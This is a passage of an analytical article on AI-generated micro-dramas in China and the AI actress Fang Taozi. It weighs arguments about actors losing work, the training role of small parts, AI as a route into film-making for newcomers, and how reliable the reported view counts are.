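Zhang Peng, a cultural researcher at Nanjing Normal University, gave one of the most specific warnings in the dispute over Fang. He told Li that AI dramas raised concerns about lower-level jobs in short dramas, advertising, background acting and voice work. Later in August he told Li and Li that he expected structural disruption for short-drama actors rather than immediate wholesale replacement, and he took much the same position in November in Jiang's *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions* (2026). Shi also limits himself to the mildest claim, focusing on which parts of acting AI can automate.

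A rumour spread in March that Chinese dramas would soon need no human actors below the second male lead, according to ETtoday's *陸劇爆「男二以下角色AI取代」 真人演員陷失業焦慮*. At an industry conference that month, Feng Shengyong, who heads the television drama department of the national broadcasting regulator, urged actors to make themselves irreplaceable. By then, some platforms had begun to try series with human leads and AI supporting roles, as 世界新聞網's *演成影后誰來領獎？* reported. If this became standard, the profession would survive, but most actors might lose their living because a cast has only a few leads.

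The actress Hao Lei has said that AI could replace 90% of actors in the long run, according to The Standard's *Short AI films shake up micro drama industry*. In *Quiet on set. How AI transformed China’s microdrama scene*, Junlin, a 24-year-old micro-drama actor in Hengdian, told McCarthy and Jiang she was sure that AI could never replace human performers in general, but feared that it "might be able to replace me".

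Whether actors lose their living also depends on what counts as acting. Luo Xinyuan, 21, spent more than a year making short dramas in Hengdian. Since May she has worked at a scenic area, playing the heroine of a famous martial arts novel. Her move would count as a lost screen job, but she might still count as a working performer because she performs for a living.

Ji thinks AI may replace the whole film and television industry, including actors. For that to happen, generated performers have to move well beyond phone serials, and companies have started to try. On 23 October Chinese cinemas began showing *Sanxingdui: Future Past* (《三星堆：未来往事》), a 100-minute feature with no human actors on screen. 巨潮WAVE describes it as the first film made with AI from start to finish to receive a Chinese cinema licence. Ji's forecast also requires audiences to accept such films in place of ordinary ones, and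 a licence and a release don't establish that they will.

### How small parts train later actors

The profession could also shrink without any such advance in AI. Actors often start as extras, move on to supporting roles and then play leads. Tiền Phong reports that AI is interrupting this progression by taking the small parts that give newcomers experience. OECD's *Controversy Over Proposed AI Replacement of Crowd Actors in China* (2026), a brief AI-written summary, reports that the entertainer Huang An raised a similar worry about talent in March.

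Several Hengdian actors followed this route. Li Jiao'e arrived in 2024 and worked as an extra for a little over 100 yuan a day, then rose to featured parts at more than 1,000. Wu Weibin started as an extra in 2023 and became one of the best-known actors playing fathers in micro-dramas. Zhuang Wenjie, who left in April, told McCarthy and Jiang that she had felt almost ready to audition for more prominent roles when the jobs dried up.

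Micro-dramas had opened this route to far more people. Bi Zhiqiang, who has acted in Hengdian since 2021, recalled that many people joined without having studied acting. If low-budget live-action serials disappear, newcomers like them lose both their first job and the place where they learn to act.

The training argument is strong because it would hold even if AI never matched a good lead actor. Each producer saves money by generating the small parts and has little reason to pay to train newcomers, who can take their experience to a competitor. Together, producers could therefore cut off the supply of human leads even if they still wanted them.

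The argument assumes that actors have no other adequate way to learn. Li Xiaolong has at least one, since he is at a drama academy and appears in a short play. Tiền Phong reports that some acting schools are attracting less interest from applicants, which could narrow that route. In *I've Seen This Before*, Bayne remembers when American actors could move from guest parts to recurring roles and perhaps a regular place in a series, and then watched careers disappear when reality television arrived. Bayne thinks the present change is different, but American screen acting outlived reality television, so a profession can lose many of its early jobs and survive.

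### Which premises are open to test

Hongguo, ByteDance's micro-drama app, now labels AI and live-action series as separate categories, so its viewing records could show which kind people choose when they know the difference. But a better plot or a bigger promotion might also explain the choice. A cleaner test would be to make two versions of the same script, one filmed and one generated, and compare how many viewers finish each. The result would also show whether generated performers are good enough, which in this argument means only that viewers keep watching. Someone would have to repeat the test as the models improve.

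Costs are easier to check, since producers have invoices. But producers choose formats for profit, not just low cost, and a platform can change which format is more profitable. According to Tang, one Hongguo programme guarantees around 300,000 yuan for a live-action project and around 100,000 for an AI one. The higher guarantee can make live action more profitable even though it costs more to produce.

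A survey could establish how many actors depend on cheap drama for their income. The training argument will take longer to settle, because a shortage of experienced leads might not appear for a decade or more. In the meantime, researchers could look at how today's leading actors began. If most of them trained at drama academies and never worked as extras or in other small screen parts, losing those jobs would threaten the next generation of leads much less.

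## The case that human actors will keep their place

At the Busan International Film Festival on 7 October 2026, reporters asked Fan Bingbing, once among China's highest-paid stars, how AI was changing film. She said she sometimes watches AI-generated micro-dramas and doesn't dislike them, but can't remember the actors' faces however many she watches (The Straits Times, *Fan Bingbing becomes an old man’s sexual fantasy in her latest film*, 2026). She doesn't believe AI can replace the emotion in a performance or the life experience actors bring to it. The Argentine site Formosa Deportiva reported that she gave the acting in Lee Chang-dong's *Possible Love* as an example.

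Accounts differ on how strong a claim she made. *Fan Bingbing* (Jo, 2026), machine-translated from Korean, quotes her as saying that AI "can never play me as an actor". In HK01's report, she is sure only that AI won't replace actors "at this stage".

Better models could fix the sameness of the faces, and Fan allowed that time might change it. Her point about experience goes further, but it protects jobs only if several things are true. An actor's life, and what happens between actors in a scene, must add something that a model can't copy. Viewers must notice or care that it is missing, and care enough to choose and pay for human actors. Stars also need viewers to want a person who exists off the screen.

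### What an actor adds

Li Xiaolong, the drama student who thinks generated performers may be good enough for plot-driven serials, told China Daily that one of his teachers defined acting as "living people performing living people for living people". The definition fits the stage best, where actor and audience share a room, since people watching on a phone see a recording even when every actor is human.

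At a forum in Shanghai in November, Hu Qiang, president of the Beijing Film Academy, said that AI can generate a person in tears but asked whether it can understand why that person would rather not cry (China Youth Daily, *表演专业如何应对“AI表演”？*, 2026). In his view, an actor works out the logic of a character's life, and a character's choices move us more than the amount of emotion the character shows.

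Other defenders of human acting emphasize its unplanned moments. A commentary in China Daily points out that actors improvised the memorable parts of many classic scenes. The director Lu Chuan thinks the best performances often come from mistakes and loss of control, and that AI may eliminate them, according to IT之家's *导演陆川称AI生成像预制菜，自己正用AI同时推进五部电影* (2026). He compares generated footage to ready meals, though he is also using AI to prepare five films.

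But a viewer sees only the result, and much of a screen performance comes from the editing. According to Vsevolod Pudovkin, his colleague, the Soviet director Lev Kuleshov, paired the same shot of an actor's blank face with shots of a plate of soup, a dead woman and a child at play around 1920, and audiences praised the actor for showing a different feeling each time. If viewers can supply the feeling themselves, the face may not need to belong to someone who has lived. At the forum where Hu spoke, the actor and director Xu Zheng suggested improving a veteran actor's already good performance by retouching the eyes to make them slightly moister.

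Kuleshov's method works for a reaction shot but helps less in a long scene where two people gradually change each other's minds, because the editor has to show the change happening. Human actors can adjust to each other throughout such a scene, whereas a studio using AI has to assemble it from separate clips. The human advantage should therefore be largest in long, continuous scenes, which micro-dramas seldom have.

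Unplanned moments are a weaker argument for human actors, because the many attempts that Feifeifei's team made at a single shot also contained plenty of them. An actor's unplanned moments usually grow out of the scene so far, while a model's come from random noise, but a director can keep the one that fits and the audience will never see the others.

The makers can also supply the lived experience. Hu Hai, one of the three people behind *The Inverse Zone*, told Li and Li that people still control the "soul" of the series. Fang's unpaid work comes from her director's own past, and a former model can recognise the right kind of tiredness in a clip. This damages the case for actors more than the point about editing does, because even if drama needs lived experience, it can come from someone who never appears on camera.

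Human actors can still contribute their knowledge of how a character would behave. Xie Wei, the Party secretary of the Shanghai Theatre Academy, says that AI can't produce a character's momentary pause or the slight tremble at the corner of a mouth. He is probably wrong about the images, since AI can draw a tremble, but somebody has to know that the tremble belongs there. Feifeifei knows this for a young model but may not know it for a widowed farmer. A film with twelve actors can draw on their experience as well as the director's, while a team of three has only its own.

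### Noticing the difference and caring about it

Xu says he has seen performances in AI dramas that were better than bad human ones, and that AI at least meets a basic standard. He told the forum that actors who want to avoid replacement need more "soul" in their work than an algorithm can calculate. His argument therefore defends only good actors. Yin Jiaxuan, a micro-drama actor who now takes more work at tourist attractions, says something similar in Jiang's report. He believes audiences can tell the two forms apart and that AI affects highly skilled actors less.

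The columnist AI价值官 argues that Fang's success is good news for human actors because people like her for seeming real, with her small moles and make-up that fades over a working day. In the columnist's view, viewers want imperfection and surprise, which human actors have plenty of. But Fang's team designed her imperfections. Any studio can generate a visible flaw once viewers reward it, so human actors will lose that advantage unless viewers also care where the flaw came from.

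A viewer might prefer human acting because it looks better, or because a human did it. The first preference weakens as models improve, but the second could survive even a perfect imitation. Experiments can separate the two by showing viewers the same clip with different labels, human or AI. Mark Wachholz, a Berlin filmmaker who made an AI short with the Chinese director Hou Zuxin, hopes viewers will come to see such works simply as movies, according to CNA's *AI is rewriting China’s filmmaking rulebook, but the script isn’t finished* (2026). If they do, human actors will have an advantage only where their acting looks better.

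### Will human acting become more valuable?

On 12 June, the day *The Laid-off Girl* came out, Tony Leung Chiu-wai was in Shanghai as president of the film festival's jury. He compared human and generated performers to natural and artificial diamonds, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai film festival opens on June 12* (2026). Xie made the same argument, saying that true performances become scarcer as technology makes it easier for a performance to look right.

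The comparison with diamonds is good because a laboratory diamond can be physically identical to a natural one. People who pay more for the natural stone are paying for its origin, and they need proof of that origin, which gem laboratories provide. Hongguo's separate labels for AI and live-action series give viewers similar information, and the Academy that awards the Oscars has changed its rules on AI actors, according to Duke University's Sanford School.

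Natural diamonds, however, have lost value since 2022, partly because many buyers were content with artificial ones. Scarcity raises a price only if enough people still want the thing. Human actors aren't scarce in Hengdian, where thousands are looking for work. Productions that hire them may become scarce, which would help only the few they hire. Xie mentioned people who already call live-action filming a future "intangible heritage". This is the official Chinese term for traditions such as old crafts and operas, which usually survive with few people practising them.

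A very large audience watches AI-generated performers for free, but ticket sales offer some evidence that few people will pay to see them. *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, an AI feature that opened in October, earned just over 1.18 million yuan in four days and drew roughly one viewer per screening on its first day, according to City News Service's *China's First Fully AI-Made Cinema Feature Draws Sparse Audiences*. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国首部获公映许可AI长片《三星堆》票房遇冷* (2026) reports that the film cost more than ten million yuan to make, and that generated short dramas drew over 200 billion plays on Douyin in September alone.

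That result can't show how much viewers value actors, because the film had no famous names, opened in a quiet period, and had inconsistent characters and lip movements that didn't match the speech. One person at a free preview said she would pay for an AI film if it matched *Avatar* in the cinema, so her objection was to the quality.

City News Service contrasts the film with *Niu Lai*, a crude-looking animation that a mother and son spent five years making for less than 100,000 yuan. Their story drew the public, and *Niu Lai* took in 64.288 million yuan. This is good evidence that people will pay for human effort, but *Niu Lai* also has no actors on screen, so the audience was paying for the effort of its makers. A touching story about its maker could help a generated series in the same way, and Feifeifei, the forgotten model who gave her heroine a better career, already has one.

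Some companies are investing in human performers. Hongguo's guaranteed budget for live-action productions in 2026 exceeds 1.5 billion yuan, and average funding per title is up about 60% from the year before, according to the Chinese news site Jiemian. Hongguo's owner, ByteDance, also makes the AI video generator Seedance and can see what its users watch, so it has little reason to pay for actors out of sentiment. But the broadcasting regulator wants platforms to support live action, so the spending may be as much a response to the regulator as to audience demand.

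### Stars and virtual idols

A young actress whom companies had approached for her likeness told The World of Chinese (2026) that she wants people to see her for who she is. "I can’t become a star by selling my face to AI," she said. Liu, a Shanghai casting agent, advises unknown actors to sell their likenesses when they can, but warns established ones that the more they license, the fewer real roles they will get. His advice assumes that a star's value depends on scarcity.

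Digital doubles of older stars support the actress's view. Joey Wong, the lead of the 1987 film *A Chinese Ghost Story*, licensed her youthful likeness for an AI game trailer in 2026. Guo Yanmin, a professor at the Communication University of China, says in The Straits Times' *A Chinese Ghost Story star Joey Wong ‘returns’* that such doubles depend on the audience's attachment to the real performer. But Guo expects wholly generated actors to be more disruptive, and says they could appear in compelling productions if the script and direction are good enough.

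Virtual idols are the main evidence that a star doesn't need a body. Shi Wenxue, the critic who traces Fang back to Alvin and the Chipmunks, told Li that AI stars have already arrived, but sees Fang as a technological advance within a longer tradition. Ross Bagdasarian created the singing chipmunks in 1958 by speeding up recordings of his own voice. Hatsune Miku appeared in 2007 as the face of a singing synthesiser built from the voice of the actress Saki Fujita, and Luo Tianyi, also built from a human voice, followed in China in 2012. Liu Yexi, a make-up artist who hunts demons, appeared on Douyin in 2021 with a nearly human face.

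These characters became famous without putting human singers or actors out of work on any large scale. That does not show that Fang will be equally harmless, and Shi does not claim that it does. The earlier figures mostly did things for which nobody would have hired a human. Songwriters used Miku because they wanted a synthetic singer, and the chipmunks did not fill roles meant for people. The characters also kept some human performers employed, at least as voices.

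Fang plays a young woman with a job, a boyfriend and rent to pay, a part that any young actress could take. Without AI tools, her director, who had filmed real people for eight years, might have cast a human actress or might never have made the series. Fang took someone's role only in the first case. CNA reports that more than 95% of the micro-dramas released in China in the first quarter of 2026 were AI-generated, compared with almost none a year earlier. Human performers could work alongside a handful of virtual idols much more easily than they could alongside AI-generated series on that scale.

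Viewers also compare a generated performer who looks human with real actors. When Yaoke Media introduced its two generated actors in March, one commenter said that if everything was going to be AI, they would rather watch anime, according to MGR Online's *เตรียมตกงานกันทั้งวงการ?* (2026). That viewer had no objection to artificial characters as such. Fang faces comparison with actresses in every shot, whereas Miku doesn't have to pass for a woman. This may slow Fang's successors down, but if they compare well, they can take parts that Miku never could.

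Live work is safer for human actors than screen work. Yin says some tourist attractions prefer actors with screen experience because they handle spontaneous exchanges with visitors better. A character on a screen can't yet walk through a park and answer a child. These jobs let actors keep performing in person, though not necessarily in the screen careers they wanted.

### Where each view could be right

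Lu Beike, who worked on the television serial *Three-Body*, told the L.A. Times that fully generated films and dramas are far from ready for prime time. He doesn't deny that AI can produce an ancient city or a naval battle, but he asks whether the shot meets the standard of a top-tier production. The failures he described involve light and depth, so they aren't much evidence about acting. But his standard explains how he can be right about big-budget television while producers in Hengdian cancel live-action serials.

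In The Standard's *Action without actors*, the economist Song Qinghui expects actors to keep their place in parts that need complex emotion or improvisation, while newcomers and lesser-known actors come under growing pressure. In China Daily's *Forum discusses AI's role in reshaping the film industry*, the director Li Shaohong predicts that films may come in two versions, one with real actors and one with generated characters. She also thinks that independent stories about human complexity will be hard for AI.

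Some producers who defend human actors also make AI productions. Yu Zheng says that skilled actors needn't worry, and is developing AI series. Guo Jingyu asked why anyone would use fake people for a drama that real people can perform, then supervised a film with an entirely AI-generated cast. United Daily News's *中首部AI電影來了* (2026) reports that critics accused him of double standards and that he called the film an efficiency experiment. Both men can be consistent if they mean that actors are safe in only some productions.

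The actress Hao Lei thinks AI could replace 90% of actors in the long run. If it did, Fan would probably still have work but most actors at Hengdian would not, so the two views need not conflict much.

The line between the tiers may move, however. Gong Yu, the chief executive of iQIYI, said in an interview published in May that more than half of leading film and television works could be AI-generated within five years. His company is building an AI production platform and so has a stake in this forecast, but the forecast covers the productions that Lu has in mind. Xu imagines a different arrangement, in which crews record the actors' performances in full and AI replaces much of the large-scale production around them. A lead actor could then keep her part in a film that no longer needs extras.

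## The case that generation opens film-making to newcomers

Feifeifei doesn't think AI is competing with people. She told 澎湃新闻 that there are people behind Taozi, meaning her own team. For her and other small producers, AI is mainly a way for people who could never afford a film crew to make drama. On this view, the right comparison for *The Laid-off Girl* is no series at all, because nobody would have paid to film it.

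### Dramas that nobody would have filmed

The release figures partly support this argument. China released 430,000 micro-dramas in the first eight months of 2026, 13 times the total for all of 2025, and more than 90% were AI-made, according to Xinhua's *One keystroke, a new career* (2026). That means about 33,000 dramas in 2025 and more than 387,000 AI-made ones in the first eight months of 2026. Even if every 2025 drama had been live-action and had since been replaced by an AI-made one, more than 90% of the AI-made dramas would still add to the total.

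Additional dramas can still hurt live action, because they compete for the same viewers and money. Soon after ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, its app Hongguo began cutting guaranteed funding for many small and medium live-action projects, according to Tiền Phong's *Phim ngắn AI bùng nổ cõi mạng*. Some established companies have also switched to AI. Junjun, a producer in Beijing, told CNA that her company used to make live-action series and now makes only AI ones. The makers' argument applies to newcomers who add series, but not to companies that stop hiring actors.

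The claim that generation opens film-making to newcomers is most convincing for *The Inverse Zone*, a monster thriller by three people in their twenties. Hu Hai, one of the makers, told Li and Li that they had always wanted to make professional drama but could not afford to film it. They made cheap, short comedy videos instead, until they ran out of new ideas for them. They then spent nearly two months preparing the world, characters and visual style of the series. A typical episode costs 4,000 to 5,000 yuan (about US$600 to US$740), and one with large scenes or difficult lighting can cost more than 10,000. Each of the first three episodes drew over a million likes on Douyin.

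Sun Wei, whose Shenzhen studio employs about 30 people, makes the same case on a larger budget. She told the L.A. Times that film-makers no longer have to begin by asking, "Can we afford to shoot this?" Her team can make a 90-minute film with AI for US$500,000, whereas nobody used to start a 40-episode television series without about US$30 million. The series budget is about 60 times the film's, but the series is also much longer. At 45 minutes an episode, it would cost about US$16,700 a minute, or three times the film's US$5,600. Even so, most newcomers don't have half a million dollars.

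### How new the newcomers are

Ya Cen, head of operations at LibTV, says that AI has lowered the financial and geographic barriers to film-making. She has a commercial interest in the claim because LibTV sells the tools, but Hu's costs support the financial part of it. The makers' backgrounds suggest that other barriers remain.

| Maker | Before AI | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qin Wenshan | Safety officer on a local railway | About 30,000 yuan for an animated short |
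| Hu Hai | Film studies, then comedy videos | 4,000 to 5,000 yuan for a typical episode |
| Feifeifei | Modelling, then eight years of online video | Just over 10,000 yuan per episode |
| Sun Wei | Jobs at iQIYI, Youku and Douyin | US$500,000 for a 90-minute film |

Only Qin came from outside the business. Xinhua reports that he began experimenting with AI video in his spare time in late 2023 and turned the hobby into a company after his series drew hundreds of millions of views. The others already knew how to make or sell video. So did Wang Ze, who had trained at a film school before he made a seven-minute animated short by himself in about ten days. He told CNA that someone directing with AI now needs a working knowledge of cinematography, storyboarding, lighting and art direction.

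Feifeifei compares the tools to a car, which some people drive well and others badly. She told 陈 that beginners should study lighting, costume, colour or directing, and needn't start with AI. Most of her staff had no film training but had learned from a cinematographer with more than ten years on film crews, whom the company hired after its accounts had done well. She says she can't write a weightier story because she hasn't read enough and doesn't know history.

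The tools are therefore most useful to people who have the skill but not the money. They don't bring an audience either. Of the 221,900 AI short dramas released in the first half of 2026, only 1,055, or about one in 210, passed 100 million plays, according to United Daily News. Counting how many of those 1,055 came from first-time makers would test the argument better than any single success story.

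### What Feifeifei could not film

Feifeifei already had a company, a crew and a large following, so she wasn't shut out of video altogether, but she had to film what advertisers wanted. The company had wages to pay every month, and she kept filming outdoors while heavily pregnant. Her waters broke while she was writing a script in bed, and she was dealing with work again the day after the birth.

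Advertisers wanted wholesome, positive characters, and she wrote them until she felt numb. She prefers morally ambiguous characters. Those advertisers would probably have objected to Fang flirting with a rich man to get on a bigger stage. AI made an episode cheap enough for the company to fund without a client, though the first season had not recovered its costs by August.

The series' creator told the Chinese outlet 新潮观鱼, in an interview that 华侨网 republished, that she couldn't have filmed it with actors. She said the locations and costumes would have been too difficult, she couldn't find a lead, and the extras available couldn't have played the supporting parts. Actors have good reason to doubt the last two claims, since thousands of them were looking for work that spring. She probably means that she couldn't find people she liked at a price she could pay. The locations and costumes are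 a better reason. The whole cast of a cheap live-action micro-drama can cost no more than she spent on one or two episodes, but a story that ends at Paris Fashion Week needs runways, crowds and many outfits.

### Has the performance moved to the director?

Feifeifei thinks the greatest advantage of AI is that the writer and director have the final say. When actors weren't right for a part or were having a bad day, she often had to settle for the performance they gave. With Fang, she could reject any clip and generate another. If she controlled the performance this closely, perhaps she was its human performer.

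Puppetry is the obvious precedent, since it can move an audience with a lifeless figure while the performer stays out of sight. In *An Interview with Kuang-Yu Fong, Founder of China Theatre Works*, Fong told Song that the earliest anecdote about Chinese shadow puppetry concerns Emperor Wu of Han, whose officials put up a tent one night to console him after his favourite concubine died. In the usual version, he watched her shadow move on a curtain.

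A puppeteer's hand causes each tilt of the puppet's head. An animator works more slowly but has just as much control. At the common rate of 12 drawings a second, 15 seconds of hand-drawn animation takes 180 drawings, and someone decides where the eyes go in each one. Feifeifei instead describes what she wants, waits and picks. Choosing the best of a hundred clips gives her less control than seven yes-or-no decisions, which are enough to single out one clip from 128. She makes many more decisions in the prompt, the reference pictures and the edit, but unless she specifies when Fang lowers her eyes, the model determines it.

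Hou Zuxin, who directed an AI short with Mark Wachholz, says that directing a model is no different from communicating with an actor. If she is right, the director's job is unchanged and the model has replaced the actor. The model learned its gestures from footage of people, many of them presumably actors, who had no part in making Fang. Fang probably doesn't even have a voice actor, as animated characters usually do.

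The claim is right that Feifeifei makes the decisions, but wrong that she acts the part as a puppeteer does. She is the author of Fang's character, so viewers who admire Fang's good sense are admiring Feifeifei's.

She could come closer by playing Fang herself on camera and having AI replace her face and surroundings. The actor Wu Hankun has tried converting filmed performances this way and found that some details "simply can't be reproduced". If the conversion improves, a small team with one member who can act could have both an invented character and a human performance.

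### The new jobs and who gets them

In July the state broadcaster CCTV reported that employers' demand for AI editors was 179% higher in June 2026 than in June 2025. The text of its report, *“剧”缺人！招聘需求暴涨179% 有岗位月薪2万元* (卢, 2026), doesn't give the number of vacancies or the source of the data. The recruitment site Zhaopin may have supplied the data, since CCTV also interviewed someone from the company.

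Vacancies rose 179% in a year, but the job barely existed in mid-2025, so the starting number could have been small, and some of the vacancies may not have been filled. Demand for traditional editors rose 7%. Junjun's company now needs one editor where it used to need five or six, but overall demand can still rise because the number of dramas has grown so fast.

Global Times' *Demand surges for AI video editors* gives a much bigger number, also from CCTV, for the shortage of film workers who can use AI: more than half a million. It also describes Fu Weiwei's team of six, which makes at least one AI drama a month. At that rate, half a million people in teams like his would make a million more dramas a year, and China is already releasing about 645,000 a year. The shortage looks exaggerated unless most of these people would work on something else.

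Some people working in AI film-making trained in other fields. The director He Ziqiang employs Zhang Wenxuan, who studied the restoration of cultural relics, to write prompts and pick usable clips. Shi Yilin, who studied landscape design, generates the settings. Feng Anrong, a former screenwriter who runs an AI studio, describes the central role as that of a "translator" who turns a director's intention into precise prompts. Such work pays 8,000 to 20,000 yuan a month (about US$1,200 to US$3,000), and one producer told CCTV that people who know both AI and film-making cost nearly a million yuan a year.

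None of the people in these examples is a former extra. Zhaopin says recruits come from design, animation, digital media and IT. Tiền Phong describes a 22-year-old extra, also named Shi, who earned almost 10,000 yuan in a good month and now waits days for work. An AI job could pay him as much as acting did, but his experience is in front of the camera. Editors can switch more easily, and some at Junjun's company now generate clips and choose among them.

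The makers can point to how quickly people learn. Most students at a training base in Deqing, Zhejiang province, take about a month, and companies from across the country then come to recruit them, according to MGR Online. More than 7,000 people have trained in AI and creative work in Deqing. Feifeifei's fourth team member helped to finish an episode on the first day of learning the tools. These examples show that an actor could retrain, but they don't show whether many have or would want to. The makers also argue, more bluntly, that film work never belonged only to the people already doing it. That is a fair defence of Zhang Wenxuan's job, but it doesn't provide Shi with an income.

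### Chen Yilong's licence

Some actors can earn money from AI without retraining. Chen Yilong, who is 38 and was finding less work, signed a contract with Sun's studio in August. His digital double is to star in one of the studio's films, and Sun gets to use a distinctive face with Chen's permission.

The L.A. Times doesn't report his fee, and the number of films it covers matters as much as the amount. Suppose an actor earns 1,000 yuan a day and a film would have employed him for 20 days. A 20,000-yuan licence would replace that income and free those days for other work. If the studio can use his face in five films for the same fee, he has sold 100,000 yuan of work for 20,000 yuan. The cultural researcher Zhang Peng warned Li and Li that unrestricted licences raise problems of control and revenue sharing.

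A contract can solve this with a separate fee for each film or a share of the income. An actor as well known as Joey Wong can probably insist on such terms. Chen has less bargaining power, because a studio that dislikes his price can generate a face that belongs to nobody, as Feifeifei did. Sun's worry about accidentally copying someone is one of the few reasons for a studio to pay for an ordinary person's face.

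### Depending on ByteDance

Hu's series relies on Seedance, which he calls the best video model in the world, so ByteDance supplies both his main tool and, through Douyin, his audience. Tiền Phong puts the price of Seedance 2.0 at about 1 yuan a second. At that price, a six-minute episode with ten attempts at every shot costs about 3,600 yuan to generate. If ByteDance doubled the price, a team like Hu's would have to spend another 3,600 yuan an episode or accept worse clips.

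The makers can reasonably reply that they don't depend on one model, because a team can change models between episodes. Kling performs almost as well, and anyone can download Wan, though it is weaker. Competition between the companies that make these models should keep prices down.

The platform is harder to replace. Deng Jianguo, a professor of communication at Fudan University, says that AI drama producers depend entirely on platforms for their audience and have no power over prices. Other producers complained to CCTV that the platforms change their viewing targets and subsidies almost every month. Feifeifei's only support for the first season came from a Douyin programme. She no longer needed an advertiser to approve her script, but she still relied on Douyin to reach viewers.

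## What 250 million views do and do not measure

Feifeifei's poster of 25 July carried the line "two hundred million times seen, not a full stop". "Times seen" is more precise than most of the later headlines, because the number counts plays, not people. By August the count had reached 250 million, and IBTimes UK took viewer engagement on this scale as proof that audiences increasingly accept "synthetic talent".

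### Where the figure came from

IBTimes UK reports 250 million plays "on a single platform by late July", citing China News Service. Kira (2026), in *AI drama characters go viral on Chinese social media*, gave 200 million on the agency's English site on 23 July, also for a single platform, and credited Beijing Daily. 陈橙子 (2026), in *60秒广告25.8万，比内娱待爆艺人还火，谁在制造下一个爆款女孩？*, and 鍾 (2026), who cites STAR Market Daily, both put the total at 220 million at about the end of July. So 250 million looks too high for late July. IBTimes UK may have taken it from a later agency report and misdated it.

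星島頭條's *AI短剧｜虚拟女主角「带货」报价30万 贵过千万粉真人网红* (2026) had reported the figure of 250 million views by 4 August. The South China Morning Post story that Malay Mail relayed on 9 August helped spread the figure in English. The total kept rising, and the website Concall reported 360 million when it wrote about Fang's magazine cover.

| When | Plays | Platform | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | 200 million | one, not named | Kira |
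| End of July | 220 million | Douyin | 陈橙子 |
| 4 August | 250 million | Douyin | 星島頭條 |
| Mid-August | 320 million | Douyin | Sixth Tone |
| Late August | 360 million | not named | Concall |
| Early September | 450 million | all platforms | Southern Metropolis Daily |

Beijing Daily reported 200 million views at least two days before the makers announced that figure on their poster. Its reporters may have taken the number from Douyin, which normally shows a running total on a series' page. Either way, Douyin counted the views, and outsiders can't check its count.

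None of these totals separates the two seasons. If the figures for the end of July and 4 August are both right, the series gained 30 million plays in about four days, after gaining 20 million in the nine days before. The second season began on 1 August and probably accounts for much of the jump. The 250 million in the headlines would then include some plays of the new episodes.

Old figures also stayed in circulation. Li still gave the figure as 200 million on 6 August. In November, World Journal's *AI短劇女神方桃子代言美瞳翻車 公司遭重罰6.8萬元* repeated that number, this time as a total for all platforms.

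Several reports also give a larger number, 800 million, which 陈橙子 describes as the volume of discussion across the internet and Kazinform describes as mentions on social media. It most likely comes from the totals Chinese platforms show for views of posts under a hashtag. It can't be a count of comments, because that would be more than one for every two people in China. The number had already appeared in am730's *內地AI劇《被裁掉的女孩》播放量破2億 虛擬男女主角經營社交帳號吸粉爆紅* in July.

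### What counts as a play

星島頭條 and Sixth Tone give Douyin totals without saying how long someone has to watch before Douyin counts a view. TikTok, ByteDance's equivalent app outside China, tells advertisers that it counts a view when a video starts to play. If Douyin does the same, someone who swipes past an episode after one second adds as much to the total as someone who watches to the end. Videos in the feed start automatically, so some of the 250 million views probably came from people who never chose to watch.

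YouTube adopted this kind of count for Shorts in March 2025, but kept the stricter count available to creators as "engaged views".

The number of viewers depends on how many episodes each person watched. The series has 12 episodes, so 250 million views average about 21 million an episode. That would also be the number of viewers if everyone watched every episode once. If half the views came from people who watched only one episode and half from people who watched all 12, the series had about 135 million viewers.

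The average may not match any actual episode either. If each episode got 80% of the plays of the one before, the first would have about 54 million and the twelfth fewer than 5 million.

Time spent watching would be a better measure. HK01 reports that first-season episodes run about two minutes each, so 250 million complete viewings would take about 8.3 million hours. The total would be 25 million hours if the episodes ran for six minutes, as longer estimates of the season's length imply, or about two million if the average play lasted only 30 seconds.

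Likes give a firmer minimum for the audience size, because an account can like a video only once. HK01 reports an average of more than 300,000 likes per episode, so at least hundreds of thousands of accounts liked at least one episode. The 11 episodes that HK01 counted had 200 million plays, or about 60 plays for every like.

### How many people follow Fang

Fang's 400,000 followers equal 0.16% of the series' 250 million plays. This low ratio doesn't show that few viewers cared about her, because one person can account for several plays. The same followers would be 1.9% of an audience of 21 million, or 0.3% of an audience of 135 million. Someone who liked the series could also follow the account that released it, or Zhou's, instead of Fang's. The ratio would be more useful for comparing Fang with other AI-generated leads, if someone calculated it the same way for each.

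Her follower count grew quickly all summer. Kira reported 334,000 followers on 23 July, 电商在线 387,000 on 28 July and 鍾 412,000 on 4 August. Kazinform reported 478,000 later that month, and Concall nearly 550,000 after the magazine cover of 27 August. In November, World Journal reported 556,000 followers and continuing losses.

Fang gained almost 140,000 followers in the last four weeks of August, but only about 6,000 net in the next eleven weeks. Her follower count may have risen higher during those eleven weeks and then fallen. The fine for the contact lens advertisement became public only on 16 November, too late to explain most of the slowdown.

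Some outlets got Fang's follower count badly wrong. Citing the South China Morning Post, the South Korean paper Seoul Shinmun reported 4 million followers, while Malay Mail reported 400,000 from the same source. NOWnews' *中國AI短劇正妹爆紅！接業配1分鐘竟開價124萬 抖音粉絲衝破50萬* gives Fang more than 500,000 followers on Douyin in one paragraph and more than 500,000 across all platforms in another. In early August, 星島頭條 reported more than 500,000 for Fang and Zhou combined.

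HK01 reported that Fang Taozi gained 400,000 followers in 30 days. 齐鲁晚报's *AI短剧女主“桃子”30天涨粉25万，60秒视频报价超25万* (2026) gives a more careful count, citing third-party data that show a gain of just over 250,000 in 30 days and a total of 408,000.

The reported likes on Fang's account are also hard to reconcile. Malay Mail reports 28 million likes for 43 videos, or about 650,000 each, but 陈橙子 puts the record for one of her everyday clips at just over 200,000. Even if all 43 videos had matched that record, they would have collected only about nine million likes. Perhaps the larger total includes likes on episodes or other videos that the account shares with the series, in which case it can't be used to measure how much people enjoy her everyday clips.

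### Bigger and faster hits

*The Laid-off Girl* took about 40 days to reach 200 million plays. *Master of Feng Shui*, a 61-part AI fantasy, reached 100 million within 12 hours of its release in March. CNA's *Lights, camera, algorithm* attributes those plays to the two-and-a-half-minute first episode, while Xinhua's *AI redefines China's booming micro drama industry* (2026) attributes them to the whole series. If Xinhua is right and all 61 episodes were already out, each episode averaged about 1.6 million plays.

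XPR Media's *Chinese short drama goes viral* reports an even faster result of 200 million plays in 24 hours for a drama made with AI by Stanley Tong, who has directed Jackie Chan films. This figure is weaker evidence because it comes from the production company's own publicity.

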